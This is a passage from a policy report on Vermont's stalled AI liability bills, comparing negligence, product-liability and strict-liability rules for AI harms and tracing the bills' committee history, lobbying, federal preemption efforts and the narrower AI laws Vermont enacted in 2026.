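The developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts often limit liability for other people's crimes, but not always. Ramakrishnan cites a Florida case holding that anyone who possesses anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it to kill. H.341 lists crimes among the harms, which suggests that a criminal's involvement should not automatically excuse the developer.

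The victims must also show that the model made a difference, since a skilled hacker might have found the flaw anyway. The laboratory's logs might be enough to resolve this if the criminal used its website, but there may be no record if the criminal downloaded the model and ran it at home. This gives developers a perverse reason to publish dangerous models openly, although under a negligence rule they can be liable for choosing a release method carelessly.

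Under H.792, a laboratory could also argue that removing the abilities criminals use to exploit flaws would ruin the model for legitimate users, because security staff use the same abilities to find and repair those flaws. The plaintiffs' best answer is that H.792 counts the manner of release as part of the design. The laboratory could have given the model to hospitals and other defenders first, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted access to powerful models in this way.

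If the criminal had stolen the model before its release, H.792's test for a design defect would be hard to apply, because it depends on the product's condition when it "left the developer's control". H.341 would cover the theft more easily because its duty of care includes risks from development.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published another model bill, under which victims of a catastrophe would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* declares the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run and have a general model capable of catastrophic harm. They would be liable for any of the following:

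- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

The hospital attack would not cause enough deaths to meet the threshold, but closing a major hospital in a small state could well count as disrupting critical infrastructure, though closing a rural clinic probably would not. Anyone who suffered the catastrophic harm could sue, including the hospital and the patient from New Hampshire. The Attorney General could seek up to $5 million per violation, with no cap for attacks on infrastructure. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt. Developers that publish a model's weights (its trained parameters) would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes.

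The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for this rule partly on the grounds that victims cannot easily prove carelessness when the training and safety decisions happened inside a laboratory. This difficulty is real but not absolute. Lawsuits over suicides linked to ChatGPT already contain detailed allegations of rushed safety testing, and the Institute's own rule on missing records would help victims while still requiring them to show a defect. Victims would also still have to prove that the model contributed to the attack.

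The Institute also argues that frontier AI remains dangerous even when developers are careful, so the companies that create the risk should pay. Weil, like the Noema essay, says negligence law does not reach the decision to build a dangerous model in the first place. Ramakrishnan disagrees. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, and he sees no reason why releasing a model with a large, unpredictable risk should be different. He is probably right about a reckless release, but strict liability would also make a developer pay when the release was reasonable and a disaster happened anyway.

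His main argument for negligence is that developers do not receive all the benefits their models create. If they must pay for every harm but earn little from most of the benefits, they will withhold useful abilities. A laboratory that had to pay for every successful hack might stop its model from finding software flaws, and hospitals could then no longer use it to protect themselves. The Institute's high thresholds reduce this problem for everyday uses such as drug advice, but not for cybersecurity.

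Neither rule can make a company pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. The table uses his figures for three levels of safety spending and their effects. Under strict liability the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so its expected cost is its safety spending plus the chance of disaster times $5 billion. The expected cost to society is calculated the same way, but with the full $200 billion.

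| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer would spend $10 million on safety, although $200 million would be best for everyone. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives it more reason to be careful, because a careful developer owes nothing. His numbers only partly support this. If courts required $50 million of safety spending, the developer would pay it, since the expected cost of not doing so is $60 million. If courts required $200 million, it would still spend $10 million and risk being held liable.

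Compulsory insurance could make developers face more of the cost in advance, but neither the Vermont bills nor the Institute's model bill requires it. The Institute says no insurer could absorb the worst losses. Ramakrishnan concludes that society also needs regulation before a disaster, partly because fear of lawsuits discourages companies from looking for dangers that a plaintiff could later say they knew about. H.341's mandatory testing would have reduced this problem, although the state would not have checked the tests before a model's release.

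The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would instead limit lawsuits over "critical harm", which it defines with thresholds similar to the Institute's. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill, which OpenAI supported, would protect developers that publish safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A laboratory that published these reports but was careless could therefore owe the hospital nothing, whereas H.341 would have made it liable to the hospital's Vermont patients.

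## Supporters, critics and what happened in the legislature

Vermont legislators never voted on any of these liability rules. All three of Priestley's bills went to the House Committee on Commerce and Economic Development, which did not advance any of them.

### Ten minutes in committee

The House referred H.711 to the committee on 9 January 2024. Priestley had said she would prioritize it, but the Vermont General Assembly has no record of a meeting on it, and it died when that year's session ended.

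H.341 got slightly further. The House referred it on 25 February 2025, and the committee scheduled sponsors to introduce 16 bills on 1 April, mostly in slots of five or ten minutes. The Vermont House Committee on Commerce and Economic Development's *Agenda* (2025) lists H.341 at 2:00 pm and the next bill at 2:10. Priestley was the only listed witness for H.341 and was also scheduled to introduce five of the day's other bills.

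Ten minutes was enough time to explain the purpose of H.341, but not to work out what "controlling factor" means or how a tiny state office would read all those assessments. The committee gave much more time to bills it meant to work on. That same week, it scheduled a legislative lawyer to explain S.125, on workers' compensation and collective bargaining, followed by the labor commissioner and the state's director of workers' compensation. H.341 never received a similar review. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) lists no amendments to it, and it died when the two-year session ended on 29 May 2026.

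The House referred H.792, the product liability version, to committee on 28 January 2026. In February the Vermont General Assembly listed no meetings or witnesses for it, and in July LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) still gave the January referral as its last action. LegiScan may have omitted a short spring hearing on H.792, as it omitted the April meeting on H.341. H.792 died at the end of the two-year session, when unfinished bills in Vermont lapse.

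No committee member appears to have explained publicly why the bills stalled. The bills had support on the committee. By 2025 Priestley was its clerk, and its ranking member, Kirk White, had co-sponsored both H.711 and H.341. Its vice chair, Edye Graning, later co-sponsored H.792. The chair, Michael Marcotte, is a Republican, but he worked closely with Priestley on data privacy. One plausible explanation is that the committee had limited time and spent it on other bills, including Priestley's own. In 2024 it debated and advanced her large privacy bill, H.121, while H.711 stalled.

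### Who took a position

The best-documented supporters are the bills' sponsors. H.711 had 12, H.341 had nine and H.792 had 18, and only Priestley sponsored all three bills. H.341's sponsors were eight Democrats and one independent, with no Republicans. Of H.792's 17 co-sponsors, 13 had not sponsored either earlier bill, so the idea was gaining support in the House even though the bills were not advancing in committee.

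Outside the legislature, the clearest supporter was the Center for Humane Technology, which helped draft H.711. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, supported the general approach. Its *Legislators have filed AI ‘duty of care’ liability bills in 10 states* (March 2025) counted 11 such bills, described the Center's framework and called for "strong, sensible product liability laws" covering AI. It did not discuss H.341, so it is weak evidence of support for that bill's mix of testing, filing and lawsuits.

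The only industry comment that clearly refers to Vermont's AI bills came from BSA, a trade group for business software companies. BSA had urged legislators since 2021 to separate the duties of developers from those of deployers and to require impact assessments for high-risk systems. In January 2024 its state advocacy director, Matt Lenz, told Pluribus News that the Virginia and Vermont bills contained aspects of both, "which is a positive step", but needed improvement to work in practice. He did not say what BSA wanted to change, or whether he meant H.711, the Virginia-style H.710 or both, so his comment isn't evidence that software companies accepted H.711's right to sue.

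Several other trade groups that lobby in Vermont, including NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Vermont Chamber of Commerce, seem to have published nothing on the three bills. The Chamber of Progress was following other Vermont legislation at the time. Five days before H.341 was introduced, its representative Brianna January (2025), in *Oppose SB.69*, asked a Senate committee to reject a bill that would have restricted the feeds online services show teenagers. Lobbyists may have opposed the AI bills in private, but a trade group has little reason to spend money fighting a bill that a committee discusses for only ten minutes.

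### The fight over H.121

The best-documented fight over a Vermont technology bill concerned data privacy. H.121, which Priestley sponsored, would have let people see and delete the personal information that companies held about them. It would also have let them sue companies for breaching the confidentiality of health data, processing sensitive data without consent, or selling sensitive data. The right to sue would have expired in January 2029.

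Business groups focused on lawsuits. CCIA (2024) warned of "frivolous lawsuits" and privacy standards unique to Vermont. A coalition letter in the Vermont Chamber of Commerce's *Business Advocates Voice Concerns on Potential Legal Impact of Consumer Privacy Bill* praised the committee's work but warned of "rampant litigation".

*Big Tech Tried to Kill My State's Privacy Bill* (Priestley, 2024) describes a harsher campaign. Lobbyists told Priestley that the privacy bill would "break the internet" and that companies would leave the state. One group that spoke for small businesses, the Connected Commerce Council, had funding from large technology companies. She and her colleagues held a hearing at which legislators from other states described similar pressure. A Maine representative said she had rarely heard from Facebook, Google or Amazon directly, because they left the lobbying to trade groups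 such as TechNet.

Priestley was involved in the dispute, but the trade groups' own letters confirm that they opposed the bill and disliked the right to sue. The letters don't show whether the groups misled anyone, though Marcotte thought they had. VTDigger quoted him blaming "misinformation" from business associations with national technology backing. His criticism carries some weight because he is a Republican criticising a Republican governor's decision.

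Governor Phil Scott vetoed H.121 in June 2024. According to ABC News' *Vermont governor vetoes data privacy bill*, Scott said the bill would make Vermont "a national outlier". He conceded that its right to sue was narrow but said it would still hurt mid-sized employers. He also objected to the bill's broad definitions and to its rules on services that children use, preferring to wait for the outcome of lawsuits over similar rules elsewhere. The Record's *Vermont’s landmark privacy bill killed as legislature fails to override veto* reports that the House voted 128 to 17 to override the veto. The Senate sustained it 15 to 14, leaving supporters six votes short of the required two-thirds.

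H.711 had already waited five months without a hearing when Scott vetoed H.121, so the veto cannot explain why H.711 failed. It may have affected H.341, though. H.341's right to sue was much wider than H.121's, since it covered every violation, allowed punitive damages and had no expiry date. The committee had just lost a bipartisan bill over three narrow grounds for suing, so it had reason to doubt that Scott would sign H.341, but no committee member is on record as reasoning this way.

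Vermont enacted a privacy law, S.71, in 2026. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, so consumers cannot sue under it. It takes effect in January 2028. LexBlog (2026) calls it more business-friendly than H.121 and says it largely follows Connecticut's law.

By then the House could no longer easily override Scott either. On 28 May 2026 he vetoed H.727, a bill on the costs and environmental effects of large AI data centers. James (2026), in *Governor Scott’s misguided data-center veto*, reports that every Democrat, Progressive and independent on the floor voted to override and every Republican voted against. The override failed 83 to 52, seven votes short. An AI liability bill that passed with a similar split would have needed Scott's consent.

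### The case against special liability rules for AI

In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Daniel Lyons (2025) objects to laws of this kind in general. He argues that the law should address the harm, regardless of the tool that caused it. A job candidate rejected because of race suffers the same injury whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. If discrimination law already covers the first two, it can cover the third.

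If special rules expose companies to extra lawsuits for using AI, Lyons expects them to stick with human decisions, even where software would be fairer and easier to audit. He also expects the rules to concentrate the market, because large firms can pay for testing, lawyers and insurance that start-ups and nonprofits can't afford. He prefers Utah's approach, which requires businesses to disclose generative AI in dealings with consumers and bars them from using it as an excuse for breaking consumer protection law.

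Lyons mainly criticizes Colorado's AI Act and New York City's rules on hiring software, and he does not mention Vermont. But his argument applies well to part of H.341. An employer that used software to filter applicants would have had to file an assessment and three sets of test results with the state, while an employer whose managers rejected the same applicants by instinct would have filed nothing. Lyons also complains that complying with Colorado's rules earns a company only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. H.341 offered much the same presumption, in a form that was hard to use.

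The objection about start-ups has less force in Vermont because H.341 exempted businesses that met the federal definition of small. The exemption would have spared most of the firms Lyons worries about, although firms just above the limits would have borne the full cost of complying. The Center's approach, as the Transparency Coalition describes it, also puts most of the liability on the companies that make AI systems rather than on the thousands that pay to use them. H.341 only partly followed that approach, since it placed all its filing duties on deployers.

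Supporters also have a reply to the main argument. H.341's sponsors called AI systems products, and American law has long had separate rules for products because makers know things about them that buyers don't. Existing law also has gaps. Negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss, and Vermont's consumer protection law may not cover someone who uses a chatbot for free. Lyons anticipates this and says that if AI exposes a gap, legislators should fix the law for everyone. That is a good answer for a free service that deceives its users, because it matters little whether the service is a chatbot or a website.

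The comparison with older tools is a poor answer for the most dangerous models and gives legislators little guidance, because a spreadsheet can discriminate but can't help a novice make a pathogen. Neither side offers figures. Lyons cites no company that gave up a useful system because of Colorado's law, and the Center cites no liability statute that made an AI system safer.

### Federal preemption

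Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a conflicting state law. In May 2025, a US House committee proposed a very broad form of preemption, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

Vermont officials quickly objected to the ban. The leaders of two Vermont House committees wrote to the state's congressional delegation on 20 May that it would undermine Vermont's power to protect consumers, prevent fraud and manage data centers (James, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). Priestley, White and Marcotte signed the letter. Attorney General Charity Clark led a coalition of 40 attorneys general against the ban (Vermont Business Magazine, *AG Clark leads bipartisan letter to Congress opposing amendment*). Priestley also co-wrote a public letter with legislators from other states, including her collaborators Maroney and Maldonado. Congress left the ban out of the final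 law.

The Vermont committee leaders defended the state's right to pass AI laws in a letter that did not mention H.341. The bill had received ten minutes of the legislature's time seven weeks earlier and never got any more.

The federal government has since kept trying to override state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information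 Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the Commission has the authority to preempt state law.

The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act. Before a court decided, the legislature passed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, and the governor signed it in May 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

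Proposals in Congress to limit state AI regulation have changed several times. A June 2026 draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Office of State Senator Michael Moore, 2026) describes a letter from legislators in 42 states opposing the draft. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers and users, protect minors and apply their general laws.

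Under that wording, H.341's filing duties would probably have survived because they fell on deployers. The data sheet in H.792 and H.341's requirement that developers disclose risks might not have, because both look like "risk transparency." The duty of reasonable care falls outside the three areas on its face, but a developer could argue that a duty to warn is a form of transparency.

On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed changing the bill to set a minimum standard, so that it would override only weaker state rules. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Broadband Breakfast reported that, as of 29 November, none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws had become a statute.

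### What Vermont passed instead

The Vermont legislature passed several narrower AI laws in 2026. The one closest to Priestley's concerns is H.816, which stops companies from offering mental health services, through AI or otherwise, unless a mental health professional provides them. Its sponsors, Daisy Berbeco, Angela Arsenault and Priestley, had all sponsored H.341. The House first read H.816 on 29 January 2026, a day after H.792, and sent it to the health care committee.

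The Vermont Legislature's *H.816* (2026) lists witnesses from the National Association of Social Workers, the Vermont Medical Society and a community mental health agency. Psychologists and state licensing officials spoke in the Senate. Some of these witnesses represented professions whose work the bill protects from automated competition. No technology company or trade group is on the list.

On 27 May, CCIA (2026) and other trade groups asked Governor Scott to veto the bill, arguing that the word "support" in the definition of mental health services could cover wellness apps and educational tools. ATA Action (2026), a telehealth advocacy group, also requested a veto the next day. Scott signed the bill on 17 June, and it took effect immediately.

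PPC Land's *Vermont bans AI only therapy and tightens data broker rules* (2026) explains that under the law, a therapist may use AI that complies with federal health privacy law, but must review and approve any services it generates. Patients may use federally authorized medical software if a licensed professional prescribes or recommends it. The trade groups' worry has some basis, because the law counts reassurance or empathy in response to distress as therapeutic communication if someone intends it to diagnose or treat. The law clearly covers a company selling an AI therapist, but it is less clear whether it covers a general chatbot that comforts a grieving user, since the developer can say that it never intended to treat anyone.

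H.816 also lets private parties sue under Vermont's consumer protection law, so Scott was evidently willing to sign an AI bill that allows private lawsuits. But H.816 bans one practice, and a company can tell fairly easily whether it employs a therapist. H.341 would have let a jury decide whether a laboratory had been careful enough about nine kinds of harm.

The other AI measures require less of companies. S.23 requires a disclosure on political advertisements that use AI or synthetic media, which are a small part of the election category in H.341. H.814 mainly concerns privacy and freedom of thought in the use of devices that can read or alter brain activity. According to the law firm DRM's *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*, the bill also extends the state's AI advisory council through 2030 and requires more study of AI in areas such as health care, education and insurance.

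Priestley and Marcotte were among the sponsors of H.211, a law on data brokers, which are companies that trade in personal data. Legislators dropped its broader AI and chatbot provisions, along with a proposed two-year moratorium on AI chatbots in schools, but kept a definition of generative AI almost identical to the one in H.341. H.211 requires data brokers to tell the state whether they share or sell personal data to developers of systems that meet this definition, whereas H.341 would have required companies to test such products and made them liable in court for the harm the products caused.
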